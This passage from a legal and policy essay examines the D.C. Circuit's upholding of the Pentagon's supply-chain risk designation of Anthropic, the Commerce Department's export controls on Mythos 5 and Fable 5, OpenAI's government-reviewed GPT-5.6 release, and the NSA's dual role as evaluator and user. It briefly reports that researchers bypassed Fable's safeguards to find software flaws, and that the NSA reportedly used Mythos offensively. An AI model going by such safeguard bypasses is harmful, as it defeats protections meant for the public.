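The majority held that it does. Katsas read "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to Anthropic's later petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On this reading the developer's motive doesn't matter. Katsas accepted that section 3252 does suggest hostile intent, because it refers to an "adversary" who might "subvert" a system. He thought Lin had reasonably found no such intent, according to the National Law Review's summary of the ruling. The two courts' readings of the two laws are therefore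 compatible.

Anthropic's two prohibitions were contract terms, so the majority had to connect them to the model's behaviour. Katsas wrote that the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". According to MeriTalk, the Pentagon could therefore reasonably worry that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage". By then, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after installation. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

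The majority also accepted that Hegseth had no less intrusive option and could choose a "clean break" over a slow and expensive review of every system that used Claude. Anthropic complained that the designation had branded it a threat, but the judges noted that the company's value had reportedly risen above $900 billion since then. They held that the Pentagon had needed to act quickly and could hear Anthropic's objections afterwards. According to Anthropic's petition, the judges treated the missing earlier steps as harmless because those steps would not have changed Hegseth's decision. That reasoning would give suppliers less protection when an official has already made up his mind.

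Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "otherwise manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive manipulation because it comes after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and courts often read a general phrase that follows a list of specific acts as covering only similar acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor that openly enforces lawful restrictions would have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

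Her warning seems justified. A company that sells software over the internet can cut off a customer who doesn't pay, and according to the National Law Review article, the ruling could make even that ability a supply-chain risk. Every AI developer decides through training what its model will refuse, so every developer could now meet this part of the definition. The government would still need to find that exclusion was necessary, but the majority gave it a lot of freedom in making that finding.

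Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" against ordinary contractors (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

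In California, the government had appealed Lin's temporary March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. A National Law Review article published after the September ruling reported no further action against her permanent injunction. Contractors still have to obey the section 4713 designation, so Anthropic's victory in California did not get Claude back into defence work.

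### Why the courts disagreed about the motive

The two courts reached opposite conclusions about retaliation. The D.C. Circuit's majority pointed out that Anthropic had argued for AI regulation for years without losing any Pentagon business. The Pentagon had also kept negotiating after Amodei published his views. It acted only when Anthropic refused a contract term, so the majority concluded that the refusal was the reason. Lin pointed out that the restrictions were old and that nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

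Part of the disagreement is about which speech to consider. Anthropic had long supported AI regulation in general, so that support is a poor explanation for a sudden sanction, but its public criticism of the Pentagon's demand was new. Michael's complaint about the press supports Lin's view, at least for the designation she was reviewing. But Anthropic's refusal became final in the same week as its most prominent criticism, so the timing alone doesn't show which of the two led to the sanction. A comparison with a developer that had refused the same term without commenting publicly would have helped, but neither court had one.

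### Whether a military can depend on such a supplier

Soldiers need to know before a battle whether a weapon will work. A company that can decide which lawful missions its product supports has some control over military operations without answering to voters. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supported the government in the D.C. Circuit, called this "a private veto over lawful operations". Lawfare's analysis criticized the designations but agreed that there were real questions about Anthropic's reliability as Claude's supplier.

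Two incidents made the worry more concrete. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the restrictions. An officer with four minutes to respond to a missile attack cannot spend most of that time waiting for a company to answer. Later, an Anthropic executive talking to another Pentagon supplier questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon before 27 February that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

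Testing offers only limited protection against hidden restrictions. If a restriction affects one task in 10,000 and the Pentagon tries a new model on 3,000 tasks, there is a 74% chance that the restriction never appears. The Pentagon could refuse the new version, but it would then have an older model while its rivals improved theirs.

These are good reasons to buy from someone else, but weaker reasons to call Anthropic a national security risk, because the same calculation applies to accidental faults in any developer's model. The Pentagon could also have kept Claude for office work and used another model in weapons. The government argued that ending its own contracts would not keep Claude out of its contractors' products. But Michael had not given this reason in his memo, and Lin noted that ordinary purchasing rules already deal with unsuitable subcontractors. The reliability argument also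 doesn't justify making defence contractors stop using Claude for work unrelated to the military, and the government eventually conceded that no law gave Hegseth the power to order that.

### Where buying ends and regulating begins

The US government has wide freedom to choose its suppliers, but the Supreme Court has limited what state governments can achieve by refusing to buy. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), Wisconsin refused to buy from companies that had broken federal labour law three times in five years. The court unanimously rejected the state's argument that it was merely deciding how to spend its own money. Wisconsin was punishing companies for conduct that Congress had left to federal authorities, and its rule had nothing to do with the quality of the goods.

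*Boston Harbor* (1993) had the opposite result. A Massachusetts agency cleaning up the harbour required every contractor to accept a labour agreement that ruled out strikes. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed this because the agency was managing its own project, as a private developer might. In 1996 the D.C. Circuit applied the distinction to the federal government and struck down President Clinton's order against buying from companies that permanently replaced striking workers.

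These cases concern federal labour law and do not settle a dispute about AI, but they help distinguish between the measures against Anthropic. The Pentagon's insistence on "all lawful uses" for the military's own copy of Claude resembles the Boston agreement, because it affects what the buyer gets. Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic went well beyond the Wisconsin rule, which did not restrict whom other companies could deal with.

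The section 4713 designation falls between the two. It formally covers only contractors' work for the Pentagon, but large contractors use the same software throughout their business. It is unclear whether the ban covers an accounting program that runs on Claude, and the National Law Review expected some companies to drop Anthropic entirely to be safe. A government purchasing rule can therefore affect sales that have little to do with what the government buys.

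Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be ten times the maximum value of the two-year agreement. The government responded that Anthropic was growing quickly, but Lin observed that the growth came after she had blocked the measures.

The threat of sanctions can change whether a developer keeps a restriction. Suppose keeping it is worth $500 million to the company. If refusing the Pentagon's terms would cost only a $200 million contract, the company refuses. If there is also a 30% chance of sanctions that would cost another $2 billion, the expected cost of refusing rises to $800 million, and the company gives in. A buyer that can also impose sanctions can therefore get terms that it could not get by offering or withholding its own business.

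### Protection for contractors who criticise

In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that the First Amendment protects independent contractors from government retaliation for their speech. The case concerned a rubbish collector in Kansas who lost his county contract after criticising the county's board. Courts must weigh the contractor's speech against the government's legitimate interests as a contracting party, using the Pickering test, which comes from an earlier case about a schoolteacher. The decision covered existing commercial relationships and did not settle whether companies bidding for their first contract have the same protection.

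Lin held that the Umbehr balancing test was too generous to the government in Anthropic's case. The test applies when the government ends or refuses a contract, but here the government had barred Anthropic from all federal work, told third parties to boycott the company and tried to make an example of it. She called this an exercise of sovereign power, which gets less deference from courts. She thought Anthropic would have won even under the Umbehr test, because the measures went much further than any reasonable response to the supposed risk.

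The D.C. Circuit's ruling shows that this protection may do little in practice. A developer that publicly explains why it rejects a contract term is protected for the explanation, but the Pentagon can still designate it for the rejection. Since the two usually happen together, the developer loses if judges accept that the rejection was the real reason for the designation.

### What rival developers agreed to

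In the summer of 2025, Google, OpenAI and xAI each received Pentagon agreements with the same $200 million limit as Anthropic's. Under Hegseth's order, any developer signing a new AI contract with the Pentagon from 9 January 2026 could expect the "any lawful use" term. At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth told Anthropic that "many other vendors" had never raised the same concerns.

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon on 27 February, hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement reflected principles against domestic mass surveillance and in favour of human responsibility for the use of force. These sound much like the limits Anthropic had wanted. But a principle that repeats existing law restricts a customer less than a separate prohibition, because the government can change the law or interpret it differently.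 Amodei, whose company had just lost out to OpenAI, called the safety measures in the deal "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that later leaked.

It is only an inference that OpenAI gave in because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. The company might have agreed with the Pentagon, wanted the business or thought its safeguards were good enough. If Hegseth was right that other suppliers had never objected, fear of a designation probably doesn't explain their earlier silence, because he had not yet threatened anyone with one. Fear is more likely to have influenced later contracts. Trade associations told the California court that their members worried about similar treatment, but they did not identify a developer that had changed its terms for this reason.

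### When a safeguard counts as a defect

In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, found that it refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The government later cited the episode as a reason to distrust the company, though a safety evaluator might have seen the same refusals as evidence that the safeguards worked.

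Suppose a tester gives two versions of a model 1,000 dangerous requests from the public and 1,000 similar-looking but legitimate requests from military analysts.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests refused | 950 | 700 |
| Legitimate requests refused | 80 | 10 |

A safety evaluator would prefer version A, which answers 50 dangerous requests instead of 300, while a military customer would prefer version B, which interferes with analysts' work an eighth as often. Both would be reading the results correctly, but if one body does both jobs, a developer cannot be sure whether making its model more cautious will help or hurt its standing.

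Developers can avoid much of this problem by making a separate version for the government, as Anthropic did. The evaluator can then judge the public version by its refusals, and the customer can judge its own version by its usefulness. A separate version does not help when the developer wants a restriction to apply to the government too. Anthropic restricted use in lethal autonomous warfare, for example, because it thought the model might make fatal mistakes. An evaluator who tested the model and agreed would support the developer against the customer.

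The Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested each Claude model before approving it for operations, including on the kinds of task the military had in mind. Michael's memo did not discuss this testing or explain why it would miss a hidden fault. Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic, and the NSA reportedly began deploying the company's new Mythos model that spring. Good test results therefore gave Anthropic little protection once it had fallen out with the Pentagon, which weakens a developer's reason to invest in doing well on the tests.

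The case may also make developers less open with evaluators. Katsas quoted Anthropic's accounts of training Claude to follow a set of principles when describing how the company restricts its models. Anthropic had presented this training as a safety measure, but the majority treated Anthropic's ability to do it as part of the risk. CAISI's testers rely on developers to explain such training, and the September ruling gives developers' lawyers a reason to check the answers before the testers see them.

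## When voluntary testing becomes permission to release

The Pentagon's designation kept Anthropic out of defence work but left it free to sell Claude to almost everyone else. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its power over exports, and Anthropic had to withdraw its two newest models from the whole market. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order under which developers would show their models to the government voluntarily.

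### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Earlier drafts of the order were stricter. One would have made government vetting mandatory, and a later one gave the government 90 days with each model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. In May, Trump called off the signing hours before the ceremony because of concerns that the order could slow American companies in their race with China, Just Security reported. The version he signed on 2 June gives the government up to 30 days.

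The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Pentagon (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) 60 days to design this process:

1. The agencies build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities.
2. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
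3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days run until the trusted partners get the model, so the public may have to wait considerably longer.

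Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A White House official later told Axios that the order bars any such requirement, but the wording is weaker. The disclaimer covers only section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers that other laws give to government departments, so the Commerce Department could require a licence under export law without breaking the order. Section 5 also prevents anyone from using the order to sue the government, so a developer could not enforce the disclaimer in court.

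The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. The White House would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials went through it on 4 August with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. According to the Cato Institute (2026), the information withheld from everyone else would include the evaluation criteria, the names of the trusted partners and the reasoning behind any result.

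In September more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, they argued that secrecy favoured the largest developers because officials had mostly left smaller and open-source companies out of the preview. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. This matters to UK AISI, which lost access to new American models for 17 days in September.

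### Export licences for Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic had worked with the government beforehand to look for weaknesses in Fable, and officials reportedly raised no objection to the company's release plans, according to The Decoder.

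The government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards that let them use the model to identify software flaws. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, but Amodei resisted, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. The company now needed an export licence before it could let any foreigner use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

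The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to stop attackers. Anthropic was defending its own product, but other companies could repeat its test.

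The Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. It has regularly done this for particular buyers of computer chips in China, but never on this scale, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identified two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter: a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation about exports that could reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

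The letter also treated using a model over the internet as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that using software remotely was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote use. Mayer Brown accepted that concern about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, but found no precedent for a rule covering every foreigner in the world. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog also questioned whether the export rules fitted the case. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The lawsuit was still pending on 30 June, when the department withdrew the controls.

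Lutnick had already relaxed the controls on 26 June, when he let a group of trusted partners use Mythos. Bove put the group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. In the letter that ended the controls, Lutnick said Anthropic had committed to look for security risks and deal with them, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

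Anthropic's own list was longer. The company offered the government expanded early access to important models and their safeguards, technical staff to help the testers, and advance copies of its reports on security threats. It would also set up research teams for "shared government priorities" and supply computing power. Much of this probably helps safety, and some of it continued earlier work. But research on the government's priorities could also benefit the government as a customer, and Anthropic announced that research on the day the controls ended. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove noted that open hostility with the administration could interfere with the sale.

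Anthropic also changed Fable, training a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless programming requests. Anthropic had described what the method unlocked as routine defensive work. If that was right, the filter satisfied the government without making anyone much safer. CAISI had tested the safeguards from before and after the change, and Anthropic said CAISI's researchers considered both extraordinarily strong. If so, the Commerce Department's own testers had a higher opinion of the original safeguards than the officials who had acted against the model did.

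### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when two White House offices, led by the national cyber director and the president's science adviser, asked it to limit the release. The government had never before asked an American company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

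On 26 June OpenAI gave about 20 companies access to GPT-5.6. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* described the release more mildly, as a preview for partners whose participation the company had "shared with the government". OpenAI did not want this to become "the long-term default", but thought cooperating was the best way to reach a wide release within weeks.

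CAISI then ran more tests, while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and said the company had made many changes during the talks, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after what it called a green light from the government. A White House official rejected that description in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

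CAISI's tests had not protected Fable, but within a month they had become more important, and OpenAI waited for them before releasing GPT-5.6 widely. A developer that is waiting for tests before a release has more reason to avoid an argument with the testers.

### When a request becomes coercion

American courts have often dealt with officials who ask companies to do things the officials could not order. They treat the request as persuasion if the official gives reasons and leaves the company free to refuse, and as coercion if the company reasonably understands that the government will punish a refusal.

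*Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) concerned a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban books or prosecute anyone, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecutions, and a police officer visited one of them to ask what he had done about the lists. That distributor stopped selling the listed books and returned unsold copies to the publishers. The Supreme Court held by eight votes to one that this was unconstitutional censorship. Justice Brennan wrote that people do not "lightly disregard" officials' "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution, so it made little difference that the distributor had been legally free to refuse.

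In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA alleged that Maria Vullo, a New York financial regulator, had told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in its unrelated violations if it stopped providing insurance connected with the NRA. The Supreme Court held unanimously that, if this was true, she had violated the First Amendment. The Court asked whether a company could reasonably understand her conduct as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Lower courts answer this by looking at the official's tone and power over the company, whether the company perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences.

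*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows how hard it can be to bring such a case. Two states and five social media users sued, alleging that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts, many of them about covid-19. The Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the plaintiffs had no standing. The platforms had their own reasons to remove such posts and had begun doing so before much of the alleged pressure, so the plaintiffs could not show that officials were responsible. The court did not decide whether the officials had gone beyond persuasion.

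The order of 12 June was compulsory, so the distinction matters mainly for the request to OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called its own situation voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. The four factors support different conclusions.

| What courts consider | The GPT-5.6 request |
|---|---|
| Tone | OpenAI described a request, and Altman described collaborative talks |
| Power over the company | The request came from White House offices, but Lutnick, who joined the talks, had just imposed controls on a rival |
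| How the company understood it | Voluntary, according to OpenAI, though it had planned a wider launch |
| Adverse consequences | No publicly known mention of any |

After *Bantam Books*, the government cannot rely too heavily on the lack of an open threat. Two weeks before OpenAI's limited release, the Commerce Department had forced models from its rival Anthropic off the market, reportedly after Anthropic resisted a polite request. Officials did not need to remind OpenAI of this, but there is no public evidence that they meant the action as a warning to others. *Vullo* also concerns threats against speech, and courts have not settled whether releasing an AI model counts as speech. Nor is an official who wants to prevent hacking obviously trying to suppress an opinion.

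The legality of the export controls also matters here. In *Bantam Books* the Supreme Court left officials some room to advise companies privately on how to obey a valid law. If the Commerce Department can lawfully control foreigners' access to a model, a warning to OpenAI might count as such advice. If the department's opinions from 2009 to 2014 were right, any warning would have been a threat to use a power it did not have.

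Like the plaintiffs in *Murthy*, a customer who wanted GPT-5.6 on 26 June would also have trouble proving that the government caused the delay, because OpenAI attributed the phased release both to the government's request and to uncertainty about what the model could do. OpenAI could more easily show that the request had affected it, because Altman had written that the company was planning an open launch. But a developer that will need officials' goodwill for its next model has little reason to sue them over a two-week delay.

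### The argument that the United States now licenses frontier models

The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) both concluded that developers now need the government's approval in practice. This is de facto licensing, in which no law requires permission to release a product but firms cannot safely release it without approval. Their argument has three premises:

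- The government can force a frontier model off the market almost immediately.
- A developer cannot work out in advance whether its model will provoke this.
- Officials indicate before a release whether they object, and developers wait for the answer.

The events of 12 June show that the government can force a model off the market, at least for a time. Anthropic's models were under export controls for 18 days while its customer's lawsuit was pending, although a contributor to Just Security had predicted that courts would immediately block any permit system without a plausible basis in statute. A court might still have ended a longer ban.

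There is also good evidence that developers could not predict what officials would do. Officials had reportedly raised no objection to Fable's release, but Anthropic received the export order three days after launch. The Foundation for American Innovation argued that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for approval. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of a licensing regime, because the decision was arbitrary and came after release.

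OpenAI's behaviour supports the idea that developers wait for approval, but one of its other releases fits it less well. On 22 June it updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a security model with abilities that rivalled those of Mythos. The release drew much less political opposition, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). Either developers did not need approval for every model with such abilities, or officials had privately accepted this one. The release makes it harder to explain the action against Anthropic by the models' capabilities alone.

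The Center for American Progress feared that Trump would favour allies. For example, he could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the Democratic National Committee. He could also hold back one company's model while letting a rival in which his family had invested release its own. These examples are hypothetical, but the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's designation. The Foundation for American Innovation was more concerned that nobody could say what a safe release required. An impartial president would remove much of the Center's worry, but developers would still not know the requirements.

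### Whether the danger and the quick reversal answer the argument

Defenders of the administration can argue that the danger was real. Tom's Hardware reported that an earlier version of Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic itself said Mythos 5 was better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting flaws. An official who believed that such a model's safeguards had failed could not responsibly wait months for Congress to act.

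This is a good defence of having an emergency power, and the Center for American Progress accepted that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But it does not show that developers can release models without approval. Governments also license explosives because they are dangerous. Another Just Security article criticised the June order because its reviews were not binding, and Anthropic also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, under a transparent process set out in statute. So someone can favour licensing and still object to an informal version with no published rules.

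The government also lifted the controls quickly, which makes them less frightening than a permanent ban. But it did so in return for undertakings and kept the right to reimpose them, so Anthropic's position resembles that of a company with a conditional licence.

Later policy relied more on the companies. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a one-page accord on safety reviews and outside audits, which he described as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. If the government now leaves most decisions to company boards and auditors, what happened in June may turn out to have been an exception, but the companies' promises do not restrict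 what the Commerce Department can do.

The White House mainly replied that a developer may lawfully refuse. Victoria Espinel, head of a software trade group, welcomed the June order's voluntary approach, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*. The value of the freedom to refuse depends on what the developer expects to happen if it does.

If a new model would earn $10 million a day, waiting 13 days for approval, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, would cost its developer $130 million. Releasing it at once risks an 18-day shutdown like Fable's, which would cost $180 million in sales and perhaps another $340 million from customers who never return, or $520 million in total. A developer that cares only about money should wait if it thinks the chance of a shutdown is above 25%, because 25% of $520 million is $130 million. The review really is voluntary when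 that chance is 5%, but at 60% few managers would refuse it, even though refusal would still be lawful.

The example assumes that approval removes the risk of a shutdown, which Anthropic's experience makes doubtful. Its figures are also invented, and the real chance of a shutdown is the hardest of them to estimate. One company's 18 days offline does not prove that every developer now needs permission.

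### Why unpublished criteria strengthen anticipatory compliance

Developers can plan around a strict rule more easily than a secret one. Suppose the government would shut down any unreviewed model that scores above 70 on its secret cyber test, and a developer correctly estimates that its model would score 62. If the developer knew the threshold, it would release the model immediately. But if it thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 90, it estimates a 30% chance that the model exceeds the threshold. That is more than the 25% in the earlier example, so the developer waits. It would do the same with any score above 60, so every model scoring between 60 and 70 would wait for a review that the government did not require.

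The June order partly solves this by letting a developer ask whether its model qualifies. But the answer covers only that model, and asking may involve showing valuable technology to an agency that might want to use it. For this reason, the law firm Ropes & Gray advised developers to examine the terms carefully. It also warned that voluntary schemes tend to become expected standards once most large companies have joined, which would put pressure on those that stay out.

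Published criteria would also help a developer recognise when an official is asking for something outside them. Suppose an official who is reviewing a model's safeguards mentions that the Pentagon would like a lower price. If the criteria were public, the developer would know that the price was irrelevant to the review. Without them, it may offer a discount rather than find out whether the price matters, even though the official may have meant nothing by the remark.

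Small developers have even less information about the rules. Companies in the process can learn from the framework and from their talks with officials, while the rest have to guess from news reports about other companies' models. A developer that publishes its weights especially needs to know the rules beforehand, because it cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

The NSA has to keep its test questions secret, and a foreign government could learn even from the threshold which abilities worry the agency. But the government could still publish the timetable, the consequences of failing and the way to appeal, as examination boards do. Mayer Brown suggested that once the Commerce Department had identified the technical features that concerned it, it could publish a general export control based on them. All developers would then know roughly whether the control applied to their models.

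A formal licensing law might give developers more protection than the voluntary arrangement does. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state censor who had to approve films before cinemas showed them must decide quickly, and could stop a film only by going to court and proving that the First Amendment didn't protect it. If AI models count as speech, a licensing law for them might need similar safeguards. OpenAI received a request rather than a refusal, so in June it had no formal decision to appeal.

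## Evaluators that want to use the capabilities they test

Under the June order, the National Security Agency decides which AI models are dangerously good at hacking. The NSA also breaks into foreign computers, so it may want to use a model for the same hacking ability that makes it dangerous. The Pentagon's case was different because it wanted Claude despite the model's risks.

### The NSA's two missions

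The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive American networks. Both jobs need people who can find weaknesses in software and codes, which is a good reason for one agency to do both. But the jobs conflict when someone finds a weakness, because the defenders want the manufacturer to fix it, and the intelligence collectors can no longer use it once it is fixed.

The same officials often do both jobs. The NSA's cybersecurity directorate works on intelligence collection as well as defence, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. General Joshua Rudd, the NSA's director, sets the threshold for covered frontier models and also leads US Cyber Command, which conducts the military's operations in foreign networks.

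An agency that plans to use a model has good reason to measure its abilities accurately. The conflict of interest probably does less damage to the test than to the decisions that follow, such as when to release the model and whom to tell about the flaws the agency finds.

Suppose the NSA uses an unreleased model to find a flaw in a router that a foreign ministry and many American hospitals both own. While few people have the model, the chance that somebody else finds the flaw might be 2% a month, or about 22% over a year. Once the model is on general sale, that chance might rise to 15% a month, or about 86% over a year. Delaying the release keeps the flaw useful to the NSA for longer, but it also gives the manufacturer more time to fix the router if the NSA reports the flaw. An official could recommend a delay for either reason, and the recommendation would look the same.

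The conflict can also affect how developers train their models. A developer might be able to make its model worse at hacking without doing much harm to the model's other abilities. The developer has less reason to try if the NSA might buy the model for its ability to hack.

### How the NSA has used frontier models

In spring 2026, the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, according to two sources who spoke to Axios. At the time, the Pentagon was arguing in court that the company threatened national security. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 organisations because of its offensive abilities. Other organisations were mostly using it to scan their own systems for weaknesses, but Axios could not establish how the NSA was using it.

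The Financial Times later reported that the NSA was using Mythos in offensive cyber operations and that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the agency, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*. In August, The New York Times described the use as experimental. It reported that the NSA was testing the defences of US military networks and assessing how well Mythos could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. It is therefore unclear whether the NSA has used Mythos in attacks or only assessed it for them, but both newspapers reported an interest in offensive use.

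The government seems to have become more flexible because the NSA wanted to keep the model. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, let the NSA continue using it despite the Pentagon's designation, according to Key4biz's *Chip AI, la Casa Bianca prepara 9 miliardi per l'intelligence*, citing The New York Times. Officials were completing a classified contract with a clause that barred using the model on Americans' data. The Pentagon had punished Anthropic after the company insisted on a rather similar restriction. The NSA may have given up little by accepting the clause, though, because the law already limits what the agency can do with information about Americans.

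The NSA doesn't always get what it wants. Parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5 in June during the dispute over export controls, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026). If the NSA had been restricting Anthropic to keep the model for itself, it probably wouldn't have cut off its own staff.

In late August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. He did not name the companies involved or say whether any had shown the agency an unreleased model. Defense One said "access" could mean using a company's online service, running a copy on government computers or testing the security of classified networks. A developer that agrees to a test needs to know whether it is also agreeing to the other uses.

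The NSA's technical experts also help deploy models. Rudd set up a task force from the NSA and Cyber Command to deploy commercial models on the most highly classified networks. A Cyber Command officer leads it, but most of the technical expertise comes from the NSA's AI Security Center, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. The White House has also approved a $9 billion request for chips that would let intelligence agencies run the newest models on classified systems, Key4biz reported. An agency with those chips will want good models to run on them.

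Cyber Command's chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, said the command would use the strongest models it could get, even Chinese ones. He described the military's purpose as partly "to be less secure and a little bit more dangerous", according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). He also ruled out letting an AI system attack without human oversight. At the time, the NSA and CAISI had access to Mythos Preview, but CISA, which helps civilian agencies and businesses defend themselves, did not. The White House was still negotiating access for other agencies, so CISA's lack of access is not evidence that the NSA kept it out.

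Axios reported that the NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Mythos through UK AISI. Having a separate civilian body test models therefore does not by itself keep them away from intelligence agencies.

The NSA may have more influence over releases than the June order gives it. On 6 December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows their release. VandeHei wrote that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, but he did not name them or give the reasons.

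VandeHei also described a dispute in which the NSA's two missions conflict. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption, which could be very valuable to the NSA's codebreakers. The administration asked the companies to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. The NSA then publicly urged organisations to adopt stronger encryption, sooner than even the companies had expected.

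The warning is good evidence that the defensive mission can take priority, because foreign governments can also read it and strengthen their encryption. The pause is harder to interpret because outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA's own codebreakers continued the same work. It would reduce the danger from theft, but if they did continue, it would also leave the NSA with less competition.

### A random-number standard with a suspected back door

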